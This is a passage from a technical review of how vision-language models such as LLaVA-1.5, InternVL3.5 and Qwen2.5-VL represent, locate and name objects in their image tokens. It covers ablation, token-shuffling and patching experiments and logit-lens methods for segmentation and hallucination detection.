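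Schaumlöffel and colleagues plot B but do not state its value. They also describe the block inconsistently. The main text and the appendix refer to tokens after the image, while the caption of the main plot refers to image tokens. Blocking image tokens from reading the object would instead test whether the object's content has to pass between image tokens. The main text is probably right, since it explains how the method differs from that of Neo and colleagues.

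The results for shorter spans are informative even without B. Blocking a group of four layers clearly lowered performance when the group was in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 or the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5-8B. The text tokens could still read every other image token in those layers, so the block should have done little harm if those other tokens had held good copies of the object by then. Blocking one layer at a time barely affected naming, so the text tokens seem to gather an object's identity over several layers.

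Another experiment on LLaVA-1.5 gave a similar result. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, ranked the 7B model's image tokens by how much attention they exchanged with the text. They then stopped the text from attending to some of these tokens, but still let the other image tokens attend to them. Blocking the top 10%, about 58 tokens, cut the TextVQA score by more than half. The remaining 500 or so tokens could have passed the blocked tokens' information to the text, but evidently did not do so well enough to prevent the drop.

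Blocking up to 90% of the tokens, starting with those that received the least attention, changed the scores very little. This suggests that the text needs direct access to only a small part of the image. The blocked tokens may still matter, because the 58 that stayed visible could attend to many of them. Blocking the top tokens lowered scores less on questions about larger objects, which cover more tokens and so have more left visible.

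### Do the last image tokens hold a summary?

Under the causal mask, only the bottom-right image token can attend to the entire image, so the last few tokens would be a natural place for a summary. Basu and colleagues measured how much each image token in LLaVA contributes to the phrase that refers to the picture, such as "this place", by multiplying the token's attention weight by the content it passes on. The contribution was greatest in the first attention layer and came mainly from tokens 540 to 576, which are the last row of the picture and half of the row above it. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens may summarize whatever in the image is relevant to the question, but leave this for others to test.

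The timing is evidence against a summary produced by the language model. In the first attention layer, the text tokens attend to the image tokens as they come from the projector, before the image tokens have attended to each other. Any summary they contain must therefore come from the encoder. It also cannot be specific to the question, because LLaVA's image tokens cannot attend to the question. A simpler explanation is that these are the image tokens closest to the text, and the model may give nearby tokens more weight in its first layer.

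A contribution can also be large without the answer depending on it. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed image tokens from LLaVA models to see which ones matter for the text, and found that removing many tokens with high attention weights made no important difference.

Neo and colleagues tested the idea by blocking the last row of image tokens from attending to the rows above. LLaVA-1.5 kept all of its correct answers, even when they blocked this attention in every layer. Blocking attention from the last row to only the object and its ring also had no effect, and the results for LLaVA-Phi-3 were similar. So these models can name objects without the language model collecting a summary in the last row.

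The experiment covers only 24 of the 36 or so tokens that Basu and colleagues identified, and it leaves any summary from the encoder intact. The object ablations usually left the last rows in place, and LLaVA-1.5 still missed most of the small objects, so a summary in those rows cannot contain enough to name them. It might still contain enough to identify a famous building that fills the picture. Replacing the last 36 tokens while asking Basu and colleagues' factual questions would show whether the model can answer without those tokens.

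### Turning off the exchange between image tokens

If object information had to move between image tokens, a model that prevents such movement should do badly. Fan and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B in which the attention step adds nothing to the image tokens in any layer. The text can still read the image, but the image tokens cannot read each other. In another version, they removed the feed-forward steps from the image tokens instead:

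| Version of LLaVA-1.5 7B | General questions | Reading text | Boxes | Hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| No attention between image tokens | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| No feed-forward steps on image tokens | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 |

(The detailed table in the paper's appendix swaps the labels of the two altered versions, but its caption and the main text agree with the numbers here.)

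When image tokens can't exchange information inside the language model, performance on general questions is unaffected and the score on hallucination tests rises slightly. Those tests include POPE, which checks whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, and the altered model does at least as well on it as the original. The score for drawing boxes around objects falls by almost 17 points. So recognizing an object does not require the exchange, but finding its exact extent apparently benefits a great deal from it. In the box tests, the model must find the object that matches a description, which may involve comparing it with others, so the results don't show whether the exchange helps with choosing the object or with placing the edges of the box.

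A retrained model can learn another way to do the task, so these scores show what a model can do without the exchange, not how much the original LLaVA-1.5 uses it. In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the test on the 7B model. None of the scores below involves boxes. GQA consists of questions about the contents of photographs and how they relate.

| Change to the image tokens | GQA | TextVQA | POPE |
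|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 58.2 | 86.8 |
| No attention step, not retrained | 54.5 | 51.0 | 79.8 |
| No attention step, retrained | 62.1 | 57.1 | 87.1 |
| No feed-forward step, not retrained | 39.6 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| No feed-forward step, retrained | 62.0 | 56.9 | 87.3 |

Removing the exchange of information between image tokens without retraining the model lowers its score by about 12% on GQA and TextVQA and 8% on POPE. Part of that drop must occur because later layers receive vectors unlike their normal input. The original model therefore uses the exchange somewhat, but not much on these tests. It depends far more on the feed-forward steps, which process each image token separately. This supports the idea that the share of decodable words rises largely because the model translates each token in place.

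Liu, Wu and colleagues then trained models in which the image tokens skip both steps in every layer, so they stay exactly as the projector produced them. Text tokens attend to them in only a few layers. Across three language models and nine benchmarks, these models kept about 98% of the original accuracy. The image tokens must therefore already contain the information needed for such questions when they enter the language model, although these benchmarks again include no box-finding.

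### When the exchange matters, and why early layers change so little

Information exchanged between image tokens affects LLaVA-1.5's answers mainly in a fairly narrow band of layers. On TextVQA, Liu, Wu and colleagues turned off the image tokens' attention step one layer at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Only layers 6 to 11 had a noticeable effect, though the attention step continued to alter the image tokens considerably up to layer 17. The transfer of information from the image to the text tokens peaked around layer 10, so much of it is over well before layer 26, where the logit lens finds the most object names. Those names help show what a token contains, but they may have little further effect on the answer. Some transfer continues late, since blocking the final token from attending to the object in layers 21 to 31 still spoiled some answers.

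Image tokens change slowly in the early layers partly because their vectors are so long. A layer computes its update from a rescaled copy of the vector, so the update does not grow with the vector's length, but it adds the update to the unscaled original. If an update of length u is at right angles to a vector of length N, it turns the vector by an angle θ, where

tan θ = u / N

A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 50 by less than 6 degrees. The same layer can therefore change a text token with a short vector substantially while barely changing an image token with a long one.

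Fan and colleagues tested this by scaling LLaVA's image token vectors down to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change text, but the model became worse at understanding images. The researchers conclude that the projector's long vectors serve a purpose, because their length keeps them mostly unchanged through layers that would not help. One would also expect performance to drop simply because the trained model had never seen inputs at that scale.

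Retrained models give better evidence that the early layers are dispensable. When Fan and colleagues brought the image tokens in only at layer 5, the average over all their tests was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original model, and the box score rose from 54.0 to 56.8. Even with entry at layer 10, the box score was 52.0. Removing the exchange between image tokens from all layers lowers that score to 37.2, so most of the exchange that helps with boxes can evidently happen after layer 10. Qwen2-VL-7B rebuilt the order of colored squares on the squares' own tokens at a similar depth, in layers 11 to 20, so models may generally compute the arrangement of image tokens in these layers.

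### Models that send the image through one token

Information does collect in one place in some models, but not in an image token. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, studied Chameleon and Emu3, which learned to produce both text and images from scratch, without a pretrained language model or CLIP-style encoder. Like many models, they place a special end-of-image token between the picture and the text. This token covers no patch, but it can read all image tokens. The researchers blocked the text from reading either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it, and compared the results with LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA-1.5:

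| Model | What the text cannot read | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| | image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| | image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 |

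In Chameleon, losing the single end-of-image token does more damage than losing all the image tokens. In Emu3, the end-of-image token matters more for captions, but the image tokens matter more for questions, perhaps because answering them requires details. LLaVA-OneVision does not appear to use the end-of-image token, and Serra and colleagues found the same for Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U.

Activation patching confirms what the end-of-image token contains. The researchers copied this token from a run on a photograph of one kind of animal into a run on a photograph of another. In the best layers, this changed which of the two animals was more probable in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but it had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. Unlike Chameleon's end-of-image token, its last image token has a vector with almost no information about the kind of animal, even though it receives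 between 66 and 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and final layers. This is another reason not to treat attention as a guide to where information sits.

Serra and colleagues suggest that the image encoder is part of the cause, along with training from scratch and learning to generate images. Chameleon's encoder describes only the local appearance of each patch, so the language model has to work out what the objects are, and the first token after the image is a convenient place to store the result. LLaVA's language model has less of this to do because it receives tokens made from CLIP's vectors, which already contain information about objects.

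Further training can largely remove the bottleneck. When Serra and colleagues hid the end-of-image token from the text during such training, performance without that token rose close to the normal level, as the text came to draw information from the image tokens instead.

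## How the model turns object tokens into a bounding box

To draw a box, a vision-language model has to turn a group of image tokens into four numbers, one for each edge of the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 treat the object's tokens as a container, placing the box around whichever tokens hold the object's content, however that content is arranged. This fits the earlier ablations, in which the outer layer of an object's tokens was nearly enough to place the box. The main evidence comes from two experiments that keep the object's tokens but change their positions in the input.

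### Enlarging an object with copies of its tokens

In the first experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues picked random tokens from inside the object and pasted copies over the one or two rings of background around it, so a face might now have part of an eye below the mouth. They repeated this with ten random draws and compared the model's box with the true box and with larger versions of the true box that covered the rings.

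Suppose a cup covers rows 10 to 12 and columns 5 to 8 of LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid. Each token covers a patch 14 pixels wide, so column 5 starts at pixel 5 × 14 = 70.

| Area filled with the cup's tokens | Rows | Columns | Tokens | Left, top, right and bottom edges (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 10–12 | 5–8 | 12 | 70, 140, 126, 182 |
| Cup and one ring | 9–13 | 4–9 | 30 | 56, 126, 140, 196 |
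| Cup and two rings | 8–14 | 3–10 | 56 | 42, 112, 154, 210 |

If the 18 copies in the first ring had no effect and the model drew the original box, its intersection over union with the enlarged area would be 2,352 / 5,880 = 0.40, below the lowest threshold of 0.5. The test is less strict for large objects. If an object covers 10 by 10 tokens, the original box would still have an intersection over union of 100 / 144 = 0.69 with the enlarged area.

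In all three models, the predicted box grew with the object. With one ring of copies, it matched the one-ring box best, and with two rings, it matched the two-ring box best. This comparison shows which box size fits best, but not how closely it fits.

The box grows when copies are pasted, which also suggests that these models judge the object's extent by where the tokens sit in the input. A copied token keeps any trace of position that the encoder left in it. If a copy of token 245 (row 10, column 5) is pasted at the top left corner of the ring, it becomes token 220 in the input, but any such trace still corresponds to row 10, column 5. If the models relied on those traces, pasting copies should not enlarge the box.

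A useful control would be to paste in tokens from a different object, such as a dog. If the box around the cup also grew to include those tokens, the model might be outlining anything that differs from the background. A block of tokens that stands out is not enough by itself for the model to get the box right, at least in LLaVA-1.5 7B, which rarely does so when average tokens replace the object's own.

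### Shuffling the tokens

In the second experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled tokens at the language model's input, either within the object or across the whole image. The results average three random shuffles:

| Task | Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| | Within the object | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
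| | Whole image | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Naming | None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| | Within the object | 58.4% | 65.2% | 83.2% |
| | Whole image | 62.4% | 67.0% | 81.2% |

Shuffling the whole image makes localization almost impossible but hardly affects naming. LLaVA-1.5 7B's naming score even rises by 4.3 points. The scoring may explain this gain, because an answer counts as correct if the object's name appears anywhere in the model's list, and false alarms aren't penalized. A model that lists more objects after the shuffle would therefore score higher.

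Schaumlöffel and colleagues write that shuffling within the object lowers localization only slightly compared with shuffling everything. That is true of the LLaVA models, which lose at most 1.8 points, but InternVL3.5 loses 34.9 points, almost half its score. So the claim that the object's internal arrangement is largely irrelevant holds for LLaVA-1.5 but not for InternVL3.5.

### Why the arrangement matters more in InternVL3.5

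InternVL3.5 may have more precision to lose. A model whose boxes never passed the strictest of the three overlap thresholds, 0.9, could score at most 66.7%. InternVL3.5 scores 72.6%, so at least 18% of its boxes must pass 0.9.

A model that only knows which tokens belong to the object cannot be that precise. Object edges rarely coincide with patch boundaries, so a square object s tokens wide touches about s + 1 tokens in each direction. A box around all the tokens it touches would have an overlap of

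IoU = s² / (s + 1)²

This reaches 0.5 when s is about 2.4, 0.7 when s is about 5.1, and 0.9 only when s is about 18.5. The thumbnail in InternVL3.5 is 16 tokens wide. To pass the strictest threshold, the model usually has to know where the object ends within the tokens at the object's edge, and shuffling moves those tokens away from the edge. After shuffling, the model may still draw roughly the right box, and its score of 37.7% is slightly above LLaVA-1.5 7B's score without shuffling. Separate results for each threshold would show whether shuffling only makes the boxes less precise.

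Merging patches probably adds to the problem by making the grid coarser. The objects cover 13% of the thumbnail's tokens on average, or about 33, compared with about 46 in LLaVA. For a square object of average size, a box along the token boundaries would have an overlap of 0.68 in the thumbnail, just below the 0.7 threshold, and 0.73 in LLaVA, just above it.

The effect of shuffling may also differ between the two views. Shuffling lowers the score to nearly the same level as removing the object's tokens from the thumbnail did (36.2%). Removing them from the high-resolution tiles lowered it much less. Most of the damage from shuffling therefore probably occurs in the thumbnail, unless scrambled tile tokens mislead the model more than missing ones do. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether tokens could move between the thumbnail and the tiles. If they could, a token from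 a close-up of the cup's handle might have ended up in the middle of the thumbnail. Shuffling each view separately would settle both points.

### An unordered bag of tokens?

The language model can still name objects after the image tokens are fully shuffled, so it might be treating the image as an unordered bag of vectors. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, tested this on TinyLLaVA with 192 questions about whether an object is in a picture. Across three random shuffles, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.17 points, from 79.2% to 79.0%, but 4.7% of individual answers changed. The answers that became correct nearly offset those that became wrong, so accuracy alone understates the model's sensitivity to order.

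When Qiao and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones that had roughly the same mean and the same spread in each dimension, accuracy fell to 54.2%. In a smaller test with 48 questions, they mixed the tokens in a way that exactly preserved the mean and all correlations between dimensions, and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 47.9%. The model evidently needs the individual vectors, but for this kind of question it hardly needs their order.

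Whether the order of image tokens matters depends on the question. Enhao Cui and colleagues point to a shuffling experiment on LLaVA-1.5 in which accuracy barely changed on CV-Bench but fell sharply on synthetic questions that the model could not answer from the meaning of the scene. On CV-Bench, a model can sometimes guess how objects are arranged from what they are. Bounding boxes are much harder to guess, and LLaVA-1.5 7B's score on them falls from 35.3% to 1.9% when its image tokens are out of order. LLaVA-1.5 therefore depends on token order to locate objects, though it hardly needs it to name them.

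One explanation for the weak effect of order is that image tokens have vectors with much larger norms than text tokens, which makes the language model's position code small by comparison. In LLaVA-1.5, this effect is probably indirect. The large vectors change slowly in the early layers, so any position information that attention adds to an image token remains a small part of that token for many layers. The norms can't weaken the position code directly, because the language model rescales the vectors before computing queries and keys, then marks position by rotating the queries and keys by an angle that doesn't depend on their norm.

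Scaling the image vectors down to the length of text vectors helps only a little. The original LLaVA-1.5 answers 56.6% of a set of synthetic position questions correctly, and retraining it with the scaled vectors raises this to 59.3%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers as well raises it to 64.8%. Part of the difficulty may therefore be that the encoder's final vectors contain too little position information.

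### Where the coordinates come from

LLaVA's encoder adds a position vector to each image patch. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plotted these vectors and found distinct rows and columns. To see how long this position information lasts, Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the row and column of every image token. They used 50,000 ImageNet images for training and 10,000 for testing.

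Position was easy to decode in the encoder's early layers but had largely disappeared by the last ones. Over the same layers, the encoder comes to represent whole objects. When Li and colleagues translated the encoder's layers into words, terms for local features such as "fur" were most common around layer 15 of 24, and object names such as "bear" replaced them in later layers. Position may disappear partly because CLIP's training on captions does little to reward keeping it exact.

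The trend reverses in the language model. Position is hard to decode when the tokens enter, but accuracy rises quickly and peaks at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-1.5 13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. (A caption in the paper's appendix swaps the two LLaVA layer numbers.) At the projector, only the four corners of the image are still easy to identify. Schaumlöffel and colleagues think the language model uses these corners as anchors to find the end of each row and then rebuild the grid. Tokens near row ends are also easier to place than others.

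Knowing where the rows end would make the rest simple, but the model may not need the corner tokens to find the row ends. LLaVA-1.5's grid is always the same size, so the model could have learned during training which row and column each index belongs to. The probes show that the corner tokens are recognizable, but they don't show whether the model uses them. Replacing the four corner tokens with average tokens and then asking the model for bounding boxes would test this directly.

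The probes may also underestimate what the encoder passes on. They count only the exact row or column as correct, so they can fail on a token that indicates only a rough position, such as "somewhere on the left". In InternVL3-2B, which has the same type of encoder as InternVL3.5, mirroring the encoder's position code made most left-right answers match those for the flipped image. So the encoder's output must still contain enough position information to tell left from right, even if the exact column has become hard to decode.

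### A different source in Qwen2.5-VL

Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the language model reconstructs position instead of relying on the encoder's position information. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, that information appears to determine the box. Enhao Cui and colleagues asked this model to locate objects in RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions that each pick out one object. They chose descriptions with "left" or "right" where another object of the same kind was on the opposite side, such as "the cup on the left" in a picture with two cups.

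They then mirrored only the encoder's column numbers, as in their test with left-right questions. In 57.3% of 131 cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew a box that had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the one it gave for the flipped photograph, compared with 3.8% without the edit. The model picked the cup that the flip would have moved to the left and gave the cup's mirrored coordinates. The 3B version gave similar results (56.4% with the edit and 5.7% without).

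After the edit, about a third of the 7B model's boxes fit none of the expected outcomes. The edit also lowers accuracy on counting questions by 15.6 to 18.3 points. But if it only disrupted the model in general, the model would be unlikely to produce the flipped picture's box so often.

Mirroring the language model's own column numbers had no such effect (3.8% in the 7B model). This is again weak evidence, because that edit hardly affects Qwen2.5-VL's attention, and it doesn't rule out that token order contributes to the box. Reversing each row of tokens in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL would be a good comparison. If both accounts are right, LLaVA's boxes should move to the opposite side and Qwen's should stay where they are.

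The models' designs could plausibly explain such a difference. LLaVA-1.5 adds position vectors once, before the encoder's first layer, and much of that information fades through the encoder. Qwen2.5-VL applies its position code in every encoder layer. It also accepts images of different widths, so the same index can refer to different columns in different images.

A model can produce coordinates even when its position information is useless, so a plausible-looking box is not evidence that the model has located anything. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (2025) shuffles the visual position codes of Qwen2.5-VL while it predicts coordinates, and lists the numbers that appear most often. The method uses several such shuffles to estimate the model's bias when it lacks position information, and corrects for it.

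### Which attention heads matter

An attention step has several heads, and each computes its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can transfer different content. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used activation patching on 50 pairs of pictures to find the heads that matter for boxes and names. In each pair, the source picture contains the object, and in the base picture an image-editing model has replaced the object with background. They patched one head at a time, copying its output on the prompt's tokens from the source run into the base run.

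They measured the effect with perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. For an answer with n tokens, it is

P = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of the correct token t, given the correct tokens before it. They left out brackets and other fixed parts of the answer, which are easy to predict. The mediation fraction is the share of the gap between the two runs that one head closes:

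MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

If the perplexity is 9 without the object, 3 with it and 6 after patching, the fraction is (9 − 6) / (9 − 3) = 0.5. A value near 0 means the head contributes nothing by itself, and a negative value means patching makes the correct answer less likely. Negative values were common in InternVL3.5, where some activations from the source picture apparently conflict with the rest of the base run.

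Most heads had fractions near zero, and localization depended on fewer heads than naming did. The important heads were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL3.5. In LLaVA-1.5, these layers overlap with the peak in decodable position. In InternVL3.5, decodable position peaks much earlier, at layer 7, so the model seems to work out the grid well before using it to draw a box.

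The measure may explain part of the difference between the tasks. For naming, the researchers asked whether the object was in the picture, so the correct answer is the single word "yes". If a head raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 2%, the perplexity falls from 100 to 50. If the source run gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the mediation fraction is then (100 − 50) / (100 − 1.1), or about 0.5, even though the model would still answer "no". These models also often say "yes" when the object is missing, which can make the gap between the runs so small that the fraction becomes unstable.

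In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the two tasks share 20 of their 50 most important heads, which is more than expected by chance, though much of this overlap may only reflect that both tasks use the same layers. The model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total, so two random sets of 50 would share about 50 × 50 / 1,024 = 2.4. If both sets came from layers 11 to 16, which contain 192 heads, they would share about 13 by chance. The tasks share 15 of the top 50 heads in LLaVA-1.5 13B and 18 in InternVL3.5. Of the top ten, they share two in LLaVA and one in InternVL3.5.

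*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also finds that a few heads are enough to locate an object. It makes a box or mask by combining these heads' attention maps from a frozen model, without using coordinates the model writes. This shows that the heads attend to the right place, whereas the mediation fraction measures their effect on the written answer.

The patched tokens include the object's name, since the prompt is "Please provide the bounding box coordinates of the" followed by the name. Some of the localization heads may write the location code that Kang and colleagues found on object words in the middle layers. Patching these heads only at the object's name would show whether the box depends on that code.

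### Whether naming comes first

Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that a model first identifies the object and then works out its extent. To check the role of the attention heads, they set more and more of them to zero, starting with the highest mediation fractions. Removing either the localization heads or the naming heads sharply lowered localization, while removing heads with fractions near zero had little effect. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the object tokens affected both naming and localization in the earlier layers, after which localization depended on further processing.

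The results show that localization needs some of the same heads as naming, but they are weaker evidence that the model identifies an object before localizing it. The two sets of heads overlap, so removing the naming heads also removes some of the localization heads. The important heads for both tasks are in the same range of layers, and the test measured only localization. The reverse test would be informative, because if identification comes first, naming should still work after removing the heads that matter only for localization.

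The prompt already names the object, so the model can draw the box without naming it. It only has to find the tokens that match the name. Answering "Is there a cup in the image?" requires the same matching, which could explain why both tasks depend on some of the same heads even if neither task has to finish before the other.

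## Using the token map to ground answers and catch errors

In LLaVA-1.5, an object's content mostly stays near its patches, so researchers can locate the object by marking the image tokens that decode to its name. This shows which tokens the location came from, unlike a box that the model writes as four numbers. The same map can help catch hallucinations, which are mentions of objects that the picture does not contain. A mention is suspect if no image token supports it. Both methods work to a degree, but tokens sometimes support an absent object, and models often answer wrongly even when their tokens contain the right answer.

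### Segmentation from decoded tokens

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to segment pictures, which means labeling each pixel as object or background. They worked with LLaVA-1.5 7B, which has no specific training for this task:

1. LLaVA names the object in the picture.
2. For each of the 576 image tokens, the researchers compute the probability of that name in every layer and keep the highest value.
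3. They arrange the values in a 24 by 24 grid, enlarge it to the size of the picture, and mark everything above a threshold as the object.

They compared the result with the true outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs. Overlap is again intersection over union, now measured over pixels.

| Source of the map | Pixels labeled correctly | Mean overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's decoded image tokens | 76.2% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
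| LLaVA's attention to the image | 67.3% | 39.3% | 74.0% |
| CLIP's attention | 69.8% | 45.2% | 77.3% |
| TextSpan, which uses CLIP's attention heads | 75.6% | 53.6% | 80.2% |

Decoding the tokens gives a much better map than LLaVA's attention does. But TextSpan does about as well with the same encoder and no language model, so the encoder probably supplies most of the location information.

The coarse grid explains only a small part of the error. If a square object is 12 tokens wide and the mask stops a quarter of a patch short on every side, the overlap is (11.5/12)² = 0.92. The choice of word matters too, since tokens on a person may decode to "skier" or "girl" instead of "person". Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues suspect that this is why accuracy on the patches of COCO objects varied widely between classes. Li and colleagues made segmentation maps for LLaVA-1.5 by matching the decoded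 words to a set of keywords.

The decoding step can also produce a poor map. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that image tokens in late layers often decode to commas or to words such as "a" and "in". Removing a component associated with text in general reveals the visual content it had outweighed, and the tokens decode to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" instead.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) found that these maps often fail on Qwen2.5-VL and attributed the failures to the mixing of image and text tokens in the language model. That explanation is doubtful, because the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to the question, and attention copies content without erasing the original. A simpler explanation is that nothing uses the image tokens after the last layer, so ordinary training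 doesn't directly train them to resemble words there.

Their remedy is an extra training loss on those last-layer tokens. For a picture of a cat, it is

L = − mean over tokens in the cat's box of log p(cat) − mean over the other tokens of log(1 − p(cat))

A token in the box that gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum used for the first average, while one that gives it 0.9 adds only 0.1. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add half of L to the usual loss. They report sharper maps for LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, better scores on grounding and hallucination tests, and no drop in performance on general questions about images.

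Training on bounding boxes limits how precise such a map can be. A round object fills only about 79% of its box, so roughly a fifth of the tokens trained to decode to its name cover background.

### Checking a named object against the image tokens

To detect hallucinations, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues reduced the whole map to one number. An object's score is the highest probability that any image token gives its name in any layer:

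c(object) = max over all image tokens and layers of p(object)

In one photograph, LLaVA-1.5 described a man and a girl on a horse, with a bench and a dining table in the background. The score was 96.3% for "horse", 29.7% for "girl" and 2.4% for "dining table". The researchers chose a 10% cutoff for LLaVA-1.5, so of these three objects, only the table counts as a hallucination.

They tested the score on captions of 5,000 COCO pictures for the first two models below and 500 for the others. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing gives 0.5. The baseline is the probability the model assigned to the object's name when it wrote the caption.

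| Model | AUC of the word's own probability | AUC of the image-token score |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The image tokens distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones better than the model's confidence in its own words does. But an AUC of 0.68 means that in LLaVA-1.5 a hallucinated object outscores a real one about a third of the time, which is too often to trust a single flag. The check works better in InstructBLIP, even though that model summarizes the picture in learned tokens that don't correspond to individual patches. The check therefore only requires the object's content to be somewhere among the image tokens, not at a particular position.

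Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues also used the tokens to remove hallucinations. They took the vector t that the language model computes for an object's name and edited every image token k that pointed partly in the same direction:

new k = k − α (k·t / |t|²) t

With α = 1, the edit removes the part of k that lies along t. The LLaVA-1.5 experiments used α = 3.5, which reverses that part and makes it 2.5 times as long, so the edit suppresses the word as well as erasing it. It removed 86.0% of hallucinated objects from the captions but only 6.9% of real ones. If the edit simply banned the word, real objects should have disappeared too, so the difference suggests that hallucinated objects have weaker support in the image tokens.

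In practice the model has to detect its own hallucinations first. With the 10% cutoff, the combined method reduced the number of hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 pictures by about a quarter, from 583 to 444.

### Why absent objects get support

A single misleading token can give an absent object a high score. LLaVA-1.5 7B has 576 image tokens and 32 layers, so the score is the maximum of 18,432 values. If each value had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being misleadingly high, and the values were independent, at least one would be too high in 84% of pictures (1 − 0.9999^18,432). Real values are far from independent, which lowers the risk, but with so many values, one bad value can still easily distort the maximum.

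Image tokens also hold content from other patches, which makes misleading probabilities more likely. In an image of a birthday party, a token near the cake may hold information about the party as a whole. Parties often involve tables, so the token can give "table" a noticeable probability even if no patch shows one.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, directly measured how little the score depends on location. They computed the score separately for the tokens inside an object's box and for those outside, and checked how well it distinguished the two regions. The AUC was 0.53 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.58 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 0.5 is chance. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the score, because the outside region usually has more tokens and may contain another object of the same kind. But a method based on how highly the object's name ranks against competing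 words at each token reached 0.90 and 0.81, which shows that the tokens do carry the location and that taking the maximum probability discards most of it.

Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, therefore combine two checks. The local check finds the few image tokens most likely to decode to the object's name and averages their cosine similarity to the vector on that word in the description. The global check compares the same word with the last token of the prompt, which they treat as a summary of the scene:

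score = w × global similarity + (1 − w) × local similarity

In one example, a model mentions a dining table in a picture of a birthday party that has no table. The global check accepts it because a table fits the scene, but the local check finds no good match. In another, a model mentions a handbag in a picture of a motorcycle. The local check misses the error, probably because the leather seat looks like a handbag, but the global check gives a low score because a handbag does not fit the scene.

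Park and Li tested the combination on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, and improved AUC by up to 12.7% over earlier methods. A weight of w = 0.6 worked well, which gives the scene slightly more influence than the object's own tokens. But a real object in an unusual place, such as an actual handbag on the motorcycle, would get a lower score for being unexpected.

Later detectors rely more on how the evidence is arranged. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) combines the shape of each named object's attention map, which tends to peak sharply when the object is in the image, with the similarity between the word and the patches. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) first checks whether a named object matches what its visual evidence decodes to. If it doesn't, the method masks the regions that received the most attention to determine which of two types of hallucination it is.

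### Wrong answers with the right information in the tokens

A token map can reveal only some errors, because a model may have the right information in its image tokens and still give the wrong answer. Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often this happens by asking LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 crowded photographs, with questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?"

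To look for the right answer, they decoded each token inside the object's box and calculated the share of competing answers that ranked below the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is "red" and it ranks above six of eight other colors, the token scores 0.75. They combined the token scores into one number per layer and trained a small classifier on these numbers to predict whether an attribute was present. A second classifier checked for the object itself by comparing attention inside and outside its box. Together, the two classifiers reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

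When the model answered incorrectly but both classifiers found their evidence, Veikherman and colleagues counted the information as encoded but unused:

| Model | Errors with unused information | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

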